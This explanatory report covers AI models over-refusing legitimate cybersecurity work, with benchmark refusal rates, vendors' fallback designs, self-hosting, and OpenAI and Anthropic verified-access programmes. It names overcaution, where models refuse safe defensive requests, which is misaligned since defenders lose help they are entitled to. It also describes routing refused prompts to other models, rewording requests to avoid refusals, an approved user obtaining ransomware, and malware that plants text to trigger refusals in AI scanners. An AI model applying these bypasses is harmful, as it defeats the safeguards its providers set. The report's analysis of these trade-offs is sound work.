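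*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest newer test. It gave ten models 430 pieces of software with known flaws and asked each model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how much work would remain to turn each proof of concept into an attack. The researchers counted 587 requests as safe, including the explanations and the lower-risk proofs of concept. The line between safe and unsafe is blurry, since pairs of experts agreed on which side a proof of concept fell only 82% of the time.

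Five of the seven hosted models refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. All five refused every request for a proof of concept, however harmless, but they differed greatly in how often they refused to find and explain a flaw. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 such requests, while the published rates imply that Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half. A company can evidently block exploits without blocking ordinary code review.

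These figures overstate how often users got nothing, because Saebo and colleagues counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals were such switches. Across the hosted models, filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals, so the models themselves rarely declined. Some filters acted late, which wasted money and time. Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens on a task before a filter blocked it.

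Stating a legitimate purpose had mixed effects. On a subset of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of safe requests when given no context, and with 37.0% to 50.7% when the user claimed to be a student, a defender, a penetration tester or a benchmark researcher. Three models hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Terra became more willing to help with risky requests. The backfiring that Campbell and colleagues reported may occur in some models, but it isn't a general rule.

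Other tests show how much refusal rates depend on the task and the account. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 by telling them to attack harmless test servers whose web addresses looked real. Refusal rates ranged from 3% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models. A model that believed the address was real had good reason to refuse, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse legitimate defenders.

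*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search Android apps for unknown flaws and try to exploit them. Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. The team saw no refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request from Saebo and colleagues for a proof of concept. The two teams set different tasks, and their accounts may have had different permissions.

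The closest match to what Hugging Face needed is *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 models investigated ten computers after a break-in. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% for finding the problems and planning the repairs, so refusals can't have kept it from most of this work. No model found every problem and planned every repair on any computer.

Anthropic's filters seem to have been strictest when Fable 5 came out in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw nearly 100% refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Kelly, writing for the AI vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic telling users of its coding tool to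 expect around 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. That figure covers all interruptions, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests still fail.

Open-weight models, by contrast, now rarely refuse. The three that Saebo and colleagues tested refused 15 of 3,870 requests, a total that includes requests for working exploits, and ten of those refusals came from a hosting company's filter. They also completed 62% to 68% of the safe requests whose results the researchers could check, more than any hosted model. In the competition study, moving from Claude to Llama would have cut a student's refusals by about two thirds. Judging by the newer test, a defender who is refused a proof of concept by a hosted model can expect almost no refusals from an open-weight one.

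## Security firms and researchers that add self-hosted models

Hugging Face improvised its switch to GLM-5.2 during a crisis. Some security firms now plan for refusals by keeping a second model ready, and some products switch models automatically. Penetration testers and code reviewers are also adding models they run themselves, sometimes because a client won't let its code go to an outside company. Few of these firms seem to have given up hosted models.

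### Products that switch models after a refusal

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's network for signs of attack. Many SOCs now use AI agents to sort and investigate alerts. If the model behind an agent refuses a request, the investigation may stop halfway. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that vendors are turning to multi-model designs, which send a declined request to a different model. The second model might be another company's hosted model, a small specialist model, or an open-weight model that the vendor runs itself.

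ExtraHop sells software that detects threats on networks. In a lab exercise, its engineers asked AI agents to investigate whether someone had exploited a known flaw in Windows' DNS software, which looks up the network addresses behind website names. Many of the models refused. When the engineers described the same investigation differently, most models completed it, but one major model refused every version. Refusals evidently depend partly on wording, so users can sometimes reword a request instead of switching models, but this isn't reliable. ExtraHop doesn't say how many models it tried or how many refusals it got, so its results can't be compared with the rates in the student competition.

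ExtraHop also launched the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 companies that includes the large security firm CrowdStrike. The alliance's design for an AI-run SOC has three layers. The "context" layer is a constantly updated map of the organisation's devices, users and connections. The "harness" is the software that runs the agents, limits their permissions, sends certain steps to people for approval and keeps a log. The "model" does the reasoning, and customers can replace it without rebuilding the rest.

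In the launch announcement of 22 July, ExtraHop (2026) justified the replaceable model as a way to adopt each new generation and avoid dependence on one supplier. The announcement doesn't mention refusals, although TechTarget presents this design as a way around them. The announcement came six days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, and 15 companies probably needed longer than that to agree on a design. The alliance has since grown to 18 members, including Nvidia, according to ExtraHop's *Agentic SOC Alliance*. Its growth shows that vendors want replaceable models, but it is weak evidence that refusals are the reason.

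Vendors also have reason to use several models that never refuse, because a second model can find flaws the first one missed. When the security company Palo Alto Networks tested models on complex systems, none detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and different models found surprisingly different ones.

The harness keeps its permission limits, human approvals and logs when the model is replaced. These controls can stop an agent from damaging the customer's own network, but they are not designed to determine whether the customer is an attacker. A provider's misuse filters and account reviews try to do that.

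### Four ways to depend less on one provider

Cisco Talos goes further than most vendors, arguing in its essay on the "safety penalty" that a SOC should have the final say over what its AI may do. Talos calls this "operational sovereignty", as distinct from data sovereignty, which concerns where data is kept and how it is treated. The essay describes four arrangements that would give a SOC more control. Cisco, Talos's parent company, has a stake in the subject because it has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

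Most directly, a firm can run the model on private hardware, either its own machines or a dedicated private cloud. The only safeguards are then the model's trained refusals and any guardrails the firm adds. Talos warns that the necessary chips can take months to arrive and that most security teams have nobody who can run them.

*Owning The Stack* (2026), from the security firm Arcanum's newsletter Executive Offense, estimates that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which can run the largest open models, costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000. Small models need far less hardware, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer that costs $4,699. F5 Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products, adds that the owner pays for the hardware even when it is idle. The owner also has to check downloaded models, because some file formats can hide malicious code that runs when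 the model loads.

Renting avoids much of this work. A company such as Baseten or Together AI runs the model the customer chooses. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the company does not have to add its own. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, however, and Talos notes that customers who use shared machines instead may face the same filters and data-sharing concerns they were trying to avoid.

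A cheaper option is to keep using hosted models and add a fallback. A gateway, which is software that sits between the user and the models, detects refusals and sends the refused prompts to a smaller model that the firm controls. The firm keeps the best hosted models for most of its work and needs little new hardware. But it has two systems to maintain, and the second model may interpret a prompt differently from the first. Refusals are also easy to detect when a filter returns an error, but harder when the model refuses in a polite written reply, as the false alarms in Scale AI's phrase search showed.

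When a firm uses a self-hosted model only as a fallback for refused requests, the provider still filters and logs everything the hosted model answers. The provider also sees the requests it refuses, so an attacker using this arrangement would leave a record, and a legitimate firm might get its account flagged. But the requests that move to the self-hosted model are the ones the provider considered most dangerous, so they could carry most of the risk even if they are a small share of the firm's traffic.

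This kind of fallback does not protect confidentiality, so a firm that has promised to keep a client's data in-house has to sort its requests before sending any of them.

Talos's fourth arrangement is the most speculative. Companies in many industries already share threat information through joint organisations, which could pay for a shared model whose rules the members set. The members would have to agree on those rules, and they would all need the same machines at once during an attack on the whole industry. Whoever ran the model could keep logs and check how members used it, which would restore some of the monitoring that a firm loses by running a model alone.

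Cisco Talos advises a SOC to measure its current model's refusal rate before choosing. Talos's *Choose your fighter* did something similar, testing 66 combinations of hosted model and reasoning setting. The models examined about 80,000 log records from a simulated company network and judged whether they were real. In each trial, a model did this four times, each time in the role of a different analyst, and the trial counted only if all four runs produced a valid report.

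Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of the main comparison because its safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 attempts in early tests. Fable never completed a trial, even though the account was enrolled in Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals. The ten highest-scoring combinations, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, completed 49 of 50 trials, with limited retries allowed.

A team that Fable refused could therefore have used another hosted model for this job, and a provider would still have been monitoring its use. Talos didn't test any open-weight models, so the experiment doesn't show whether self-hosting would have worked better. Refusals weren't the only reason for failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned answers in the wrong format in 25 of 56 attempts at two of its higher reasoning settings, and a fallback would be useful for that too.

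### A refused code review and the testers who expect refusals

In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, describes a security review of OpenWorker, an AI agent for office tasks that he had recently released with Rohit Prsad. The team first tried Anthropic's coding tool with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's safeguards flagged the request, and the tool tried to switch to a weaker model. Codex mapped out possible attacks on the software, then refused to go further. The team completed the review with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a move that only refusals seem to explain.

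OpenWorker's code is public, so the team had no need to hide it from a provider. The team also chose not to accept Anthropic's weaker model. Ng doesn't say whether the team ran the open models on its own hardware, what flaws those models found, or whether the weaker Claude model would have found them too. The case shows a move to open-weight models, but not necessarily to self-hosting or a better review.

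Ng sees no security benefit in refusing to help developers find flaws in their own code. But anyone, including someone who plans to exploit the flaws, can download OpenWorker's code and submit it with the same request. In an earlier letter, *When guardrails go wrong*, Ng accepted that models should refuse some requests, including those for clearly criminal acts. He also campaigns for open models, and his letter about the refused review promotes OpenWorker, which the team used to run the replacement models.

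Penetration testers have more reason to expect refusals, because clients pay them to do what the filters are meant to prevent. The main complaint in the newsletter Executive Offense is that hosted models are unpredictable. A firm may spend a month tuning an agent, then find it broken overnight because the provider updated the model or tightened a filter. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. The newsletter cites Dave Kennedy, whose testing firm, TrustedSec, is investing in its own hardware partly because hosted models behave inconsistently.

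Testers also risk losing access altogether. On AI Security Ops, a podcast from the testing firm Black Hills Information Security, the host Bronwen Aker said a provider might read a tester's prompts and decide that its terms no longer allow that line of work.

These firms were interested in self-hosting before the refusals that drew attention in the summer. TrustedSec published *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) in April, two months before Anthropic released Fable 5. Open models also attract testers because they are good at the work. The newsletter Executive Offense reports on a benchmark in which the security company Aikido gave ten models three tries each at finding 32 newly disclosed flaws. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, found 28, more than Claude Opus 5. The newsletter's details may be unreliable, since its writers had AI help with the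 text and it lists a model called "Claude Sol", which doesn't exist.

Arcanum urges other firms to build on models they own, but it has so far added open models to its hosted ones without replacing them. Its "workhorse" is still Claude Opus, a hosted model, and it expects to keep using hosted models for its hardest work for a while. It has also built a full set of agents on GLM-5.2, an open model. The agents work well as long as Arcanum's staff control the prompts tightly.

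Testers may also find later Chinese models harder to get. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testers who have downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it.

### Code that clients won't share

Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the main reasons organisations adopt open-weight models. Avoiding refusals is at most one part of greater control. For firms that review other companies' software, privacy alone can decide the choice of model before a hosted model has had a chance to refuse a request.

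Include Security, a firm that tests web applications, lets its testers use hosted models only when a client's data rules allow it. Some clients welcome these models, while others forbid them. The firm's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) describes one tester's search for a substitute that would run on a small computer with 128 GB of memory. The tester tried models on the firm's own hiring test, a small web application with a known list of flaws. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a simple harness, passed in 51 minutes at a cost of $29. The local models did much worse in the same harness. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 matched Opus after the tester gave it more detailed instructions and more chances to use its tools, but it took about seven hours.

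Seven hours may be acceptable for a review that lasts days, but less so during a break-in. A person still had to throw out false alarms and look for flaws the models missed. The tester later built a version that only reads source code, so it can run without an outside network connection and can't attack the wrong system by accident.

In that version, an easily overlooked default setting let the model read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the software cut off the two largest files and the model returned nothing for them. The tool then recorded a clean result for code the model had never seen. Firms that run their own models have to catch mistakes like this themselves.

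Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a German consultancy, compared local and hosted models more systematically. Its clients in finance, government and critical infrastructure often don't want their source code on anyone else's servers. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* describes tests on two real applications: a financial dashboard of about 150 source files, which handled bank details and loans, and an open-source voting application of about 85 files.

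SRLabs ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4, on a MacBook with 32 GB of memory. Qwen has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so a laptop can run it at a useful speed. SRLabs compared the two models with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, an open-weight model it used through Z.ai's servers. SRLabs gave all four the same 600-line review procedure but adapted the prompts to each.

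| Model | Where it ran | Findings, financial dashboard | Findings, voting application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 43 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai's servers | 49 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 | Laptop | 49 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 | Laptop | 17 | Not tested |

Qwen reported at least as many flaws as the hosted models on both applications, and it took less than 90 minutes for each. These counts cover all reported flaws, confirmed or not, so a model could score well by reporting false ones. Penetration testers and a development team did check the quality of the findings, but Nohl cautions that an equal count doesn't mean equal ability.

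Qwen's severity ratings were less reliable. On the voting application, it rated the exposure of ballot results low risk, while GLM-5 rated it critical. Qwen also reported three times that the one-time passcodes were secure where GLM-5 found real problems. For a client deciding what to fix first, such errors could matter more than a few extra findings.

The preparation explains much of Qwen's success. Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, first divided the review into small steps and wrote a prompt for each, using the list of files, the database layout and the application's routes, but not the code itself. Qwen then read the code on the laptop, along with the results of ordinary scanning tools, and Claude merged Qwen's findings into a report. Breaking up the work helped the hosted models as well. Claude's count on the financial dashboard rose from 22 with a single prompt to 43 with several,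 and the second figure is the fair one to compare with Qwen's 49.

Qwen needed no reminders from a person during its runs, while Claude needed about six to finish its report. But Qwen still relied on someone to supply the long procedure, and it found three known problems in the financial dashboard only after someone corrected the script that chose which files it saw.

The source code never left the laptop, but other information did. Nohl points out that file lists and database layouts can reveal internal names and how a system is built. The last step also sends Qwen's findings to a hosted model, and a list of unfixed flaws could be more useful to an attacker than the code. A client that forbids any outside copy of sensitive information could not accept this arrangement. SRLabs suggests that GLM-5 could do the whole job if a firm ran it privately, although in the tests GLM-5 referred to results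 files that didn't exist. The voting application was also an easier test of confidentiality than a client's private code would be, because the application's source was already public.

SRLabs also tried Fable 5 for the planning and the final report, and it refused no requests. Writing instructions for a defensive review and sorting the results didn't trigger the filters that stopped Ng's team. SRLabs kept the code on the laptop for confidentiality, so it would not have sent the code to a hosted model even if the filters were looser.

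## Verified-access programmes for security professionals

When a hosted model refuses their requests, security workers can sometimes ask the provider to relax its guardrails for them instead of changing models. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for this, which are the main attempt to keep legitimate security work on hosted models. The programmes reduce refusals for some tasks, but approval takes time, some honest applicants can't get it, and it usually means letting the provider keep a copy of the work.

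OpenAI's programme announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for good-faith work because defenders and attackers can make the same request. Laboratories give the same reason when critics ask for fewer refusals for everyone. A claim of authorisation in the prompt doesn't prove that the user is authorised, and in the student competition such claims were associated with more refusals. The programmes therefore check the user separately, then relax the safeguards on that user's account.

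### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose classifiers it expected to interrupt some legitimate work. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only level. Approved users still weren't allowed to steal data, create or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

In April OpenAI added higher tiers to its programme, along with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on tasks such as vulnerability research. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, but it expected vetting to take time and first offered the model to a smaller group. CyberScoop reported that by May the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and had three levels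 of access to GPT-5.5.

In August OpenAI replaced those levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters outside the model that screen other customers' cybersecurity requests. Sol still refuses requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI recommends Blue for code review, malware analysis and incident response. Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less.

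OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

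Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself refused them. Saebo and colleagues, by contrast, traced nearly all refusals by hosted models to filters and fallbacks. The two findings may be compatible, since a filter that acts first can hide a refusal the model would have made anyway. OpenAI's test is also a poor measure of Blue's value to most defenders, because it covers the kind of work Red is for. The announcement includes no such figures for malware analysis or incident response.

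One of OpenAI's examples shows why Red needs stricter vetting. A user asks for a complete Mac program that decrypts the Chrome browser's stored cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Of the four options in the table, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. Both penetration testers and thieves might want such a program. However, the specialised model scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI says this is because it sometimes writes shorter reports.

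By late November, Blue users could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they needed Red to get them on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models, according to OpenAI's help page. Most approved defenders therefore have to choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. The latest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

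Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies fill in a form and verify their business with an outside firm, Persona, before OpenAI decides whether they are suitable. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing

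Project Glasswing, one of two schemes Anthropic started in April 2026, gave chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. About 40 organisations had access at first. Others lobbied to join over the next two months, and by early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

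Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program and opened it to applications on 16 April, alongside Claude Opus 4.7 and new classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests as they come in (AppSec Santa, 2026). Some of the blocks were hard to justify. Helton (2026), who does red-team work (simulated attacks on a client's systems), describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* asking Anthropic's coding tool about new configuration options in Git, a common program for tracking changes to code. The tool refused and linked to the application form. Helton applied and got approval a few days later.

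In October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms as they stood in early December:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
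| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Each tier includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so an independent researcher can now use a successor to the model that 40 organisations had in April. Individuals show government identification and describe their work. Organisations also supply registration details and attest to security measures, which for the two higher tiers include background checks on staff.

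Penetration-testing firms that want Red Team Access need evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and either a redacted report or a client reference.

In every tier, Anthropic still bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval covers only the uses described in the application. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail that a successful applicant received in September, adds that Anthropic will monitor the account and may withdraw the permission.

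### Whether approval reduces refusals

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6-Cyber are the clearest sign that vetted access can reduce refusals, though they come from the company's own test. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user, said the model finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner, and the improvement may be due as much to better reasoning as to fewer refusals.

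The results for Anthropic's programme are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues had approval, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still often refused their requests. Cisco Talos was also enrolled when Fable's filters blocked most of its attempts to analyse logs, probably because the programme didn't cover Fable. Before October it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Fable is still not on the list. Anthropic warns approved users that permitted work may still be refused.

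Attackers can also provoke refusals that these programmes don't prevent. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article by the technology services company WWT, describes malware containing passages about chemical or biological weapons, put there only to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. Anthropic's programme relaxes only its cybersecurity safeguards and keeps its biology safeguards in every tier. A verified analyst could therefore still be unable to examine such a file with Claude, while a self-hosted model with weak safeguards might read it.

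In October 2026 attackers breached OpenCode, which makes an AI coding agent. According to one second-hand account, AI models began refusing the team's requests during the attack, and a developer said matters improved once the team had access to a less restricted offering. Daybreak Blue would fit that description, since it removes filters for this kind of work. If the account is right, relaxed access let the team keep using a hosted model, whereas Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2. But the developer's impression doesn't show how many refusals remained or how much time the team lost before it got access.

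Neither company seems to have published how many users its programme has kept or won back. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that open-source projects accepted 458 of the 661 fixes produced by its models and outside experts. That suggests the work was useful, but not that anyone would otherwise have left. Hugging Face, which joined OpenAI's programme after its own break-in, is the closest to a known case of a user returning.

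### Getting approval in time

Victims of an attack need help immediately. Hugging Face published its first findings three days after the intruders' last recorded action. An application for Defense Access could take two of those days even if Anthropic met its target. WWT reports that some applicants to the two companies' programmes were approved within a business day, and it advises every company that defends software to have a verified account before needing one.

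Approval alone often isn't enough to give staff access. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to assign access to particular staff or projects, and OpenAI's controls for organisations are off until someone turns them on. Companies that use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. On Anthropic's developer platform, a company that exceeds its user limit for Red Team Access loses the relaxed safeguards in every workspace until it removes the extra people. A team adding staff during an incident could easily exceed the limit.

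Many victims hire outside specialists, who face a further obstacle. Anthropic's ordinary approval covers work on a firm's own systems but not work for clients, so the firm must register each service separately and wait about another week. The client may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. OpenAI allows only approved partners to sell security services that use Daybreak.

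OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. A company without its own approval can hire one of these firms to get help from the models, but not direct access to them. This arrangement suits clients of large security firms better than it suits small testing firms, which do most of their work for clients and have to get a second approval or join the partner programme. A small firm that already owns suitable hardware may find it simpler to use an open-weight model.

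### Who has trouble qualifying

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are understandable, but a competent defender may be refused access because of where it works or whom it works for, while Chinese open-weight models have no such entry test.

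Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers. Those who use Claude through another company's software may face further limits. A reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, says the programme is available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

Users can also lose access they already have. OpenAI told existing individual members to adopt hardware keys and stronger account security by 1 October. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a member since April whose work e-mail address wasn't eligible for the new settings. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account, but the new account failed verification even though the identity check had succeeded. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical error on its side removed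 some people's Blue access. It asked them to reapply but didn't promise to restore their access.

OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to organisations short of money. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register, but the subsidy doesn't exempt them from vetting.

Axios calls OpenAI and Anthropic "kingmakers" because their decisions now affect which security companies can compete. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios in April that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity, but OpenAI cannot avoid some of this when it weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic and the US government together review every new application for Specialized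 Access, and in June export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

Open-weight models limit this power to some extent, because a firm that either laboratory rejects can still use them for much of the work. Rejection hinders a firm most in exploit development on the hardest targets, where the hosted models still lead.

### False credentials and stolen keys

Vetting is useful only if it keeps impostors out. Helton found that the April process "wasn't exactly robust". Once approved, Helton got Anthropic's coding tool to write ransomware, which the approval explicitly didn't cover. Anthropic has since tightened the checks for offensive work. It asks for evidence it can confirm independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Defense Access for individuals still relies largely on identification and the applicant's own description of the work.

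An identity document shows who someone is but not what they intend. It does make them traceable, which may deter more attackers than the review catches. Helton compares the programmes to the checks banks must make on their customers, which likewise continue after an account opens, as the bank watches for unusual activity. Helton also wonders whether AI companies want protection from lawsuits as much as from attacks.

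An attacker could avoid the vetting by stealing a verified user's credentials, such as an API key, which lets whoever holds it send requests as its owner. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that intruders may have obtained AI providers' keys belonging to 1.4% of OpenCode users. The reports don't show that any of these keys came from accounts with relaxed safeguards, but a thief with such a key might get help that the model would refuse a stranger.

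Both companies' security rules address this danger. Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. It will also require sign-in methods that resist phishing. These rules make the programmes safer, but they add work for small teams.

### The data that vetting requires

When a provider stops blocking dangerous requests, it relies more on records of what users do. Anthropic therefore requires members of its programme to allow data retention by default. In April its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July Anthropic let those using its API apply if they set up a separate workspace with data retention.

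Under the more flexible December terms, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping its data. Anthropic's planned system for keeping records in the customer's own infrastructure isn't generally available yet. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, which a customer must arrange separately for the account it will use.

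Defenders who switched models only because of refusals may accept these terms, but those who also switched for confidentiality may not. Even with zero data retention, prompts go to the provider's servers, so approval would not help clients like those of SRLabs.

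## Data under foreign law, court orders and sudden loss of access

Providers often respond to customers' confidentiality concerns by offering to store data in a particular country. But customers also need to know whom a court can force to hand the data over and who can read it. A German company's prompts could be stored in Frankfurt, subject to an order from a judge in Virginia, and readable by a safety reviewer in San Francisco. Some customers also worry that a government could cut off their access to the model.

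### A European data centre run by an American company

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how organisations send personal data abroad, so European customers often ask for European storage. This doesn't put the data out of reach of American authorities if the provider is American. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American service providers must comply with US disclosure orders wherever they store the data, according to Agence Europe. The act covers data in a company's "possession, custody, or control", so who runs a data centre matters more than where it is. Investigators still need a warrant or another legal order. Congress had e-mail and cloud storage in mind, but the act probably also covers companies that host AI models.

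Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court or authority can demand personal data only on the basis of an international agreement, such as a treaty through which one country asks another to collect evidence. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the EU's own data protection supervisor assessed how this rule conflicts with the US CLOUD Act. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, they warned that providers could face contradictory legal duties and advised EU companies generally to refuse direct requests and refer the authority to the treaty. A provider that discloses data held in the EU because of a US warrant alone may breach the GDPR, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. CLOUD Act’s Potential Impact on the GDPR*. The provider then has to choose which law to break, without the customer having a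 say.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the conflict is. Article 48 of the GDPR leaves room for "other grounds for transfer", so a disclosure might still be lawful. The Cross-Border Data Forum called the 2019 assessment incomplete because it did not explain several of the relevant provisions. In January 2025 the US government asked the EDPB to remove any suggestion that a country's disclosure orders to companies under its jurisdiction may violate international law. The EDPB guidelines on Article 48 don't settle the matter for customers of American AI companies, because they leave out the case in which a foreign authority approaches a parent company in the authority's own country and the parent then asks its EU subsidiary for the data.

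A provider with no American business is harder for US authorities to pressure because, as Cleura points out, it has no American assets they can use as leverage. Cleura, a Swedish cloud company with data centres and operational staff only in Europe, sells the kind of service it recommends, but its argument follows from how the CLOUD Act works.

Self-hosting therefore doesn't always solve the problem. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on a server rented from Amazon in Frankfurt no longer depends on an AI laboratory, but an American company still runs the machine. To avoid that, the hospital would need its own hardware or a provider like Cleura. Even then, its own country's courts could order it to produce the data.

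### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs, 2025

The CLOUD Act concerns demands from governments. In 2025 a private lawsuit also overrode what OpenAI had told customers about deleting their data.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, accusing it of training models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, according to the software developer Willison (2025), the court ordered OpenAI to start preserving output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that the court reasoned that even short-lived data could be critical once litigation begins, and that it was too early to judge whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. A few days later, the court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider.

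OpenAI normally erases deleted chats and API logs within 30 days, but the court order required it to keep them indefinitely for users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most API customers. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan, and API customers with zero data retention as exempt. The court confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that the order didn't cover Enterprise.

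Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Judge Ona Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep new logs on 9 October 2025. The parties had agreed on the change, which took effect from 26 September, so the duty lasted about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep a limited set of user data dating from April to September. The period probably starts in April because the company's 30-day logs still contained April conversations when the court issued the order. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK no longer had to stay in that set.

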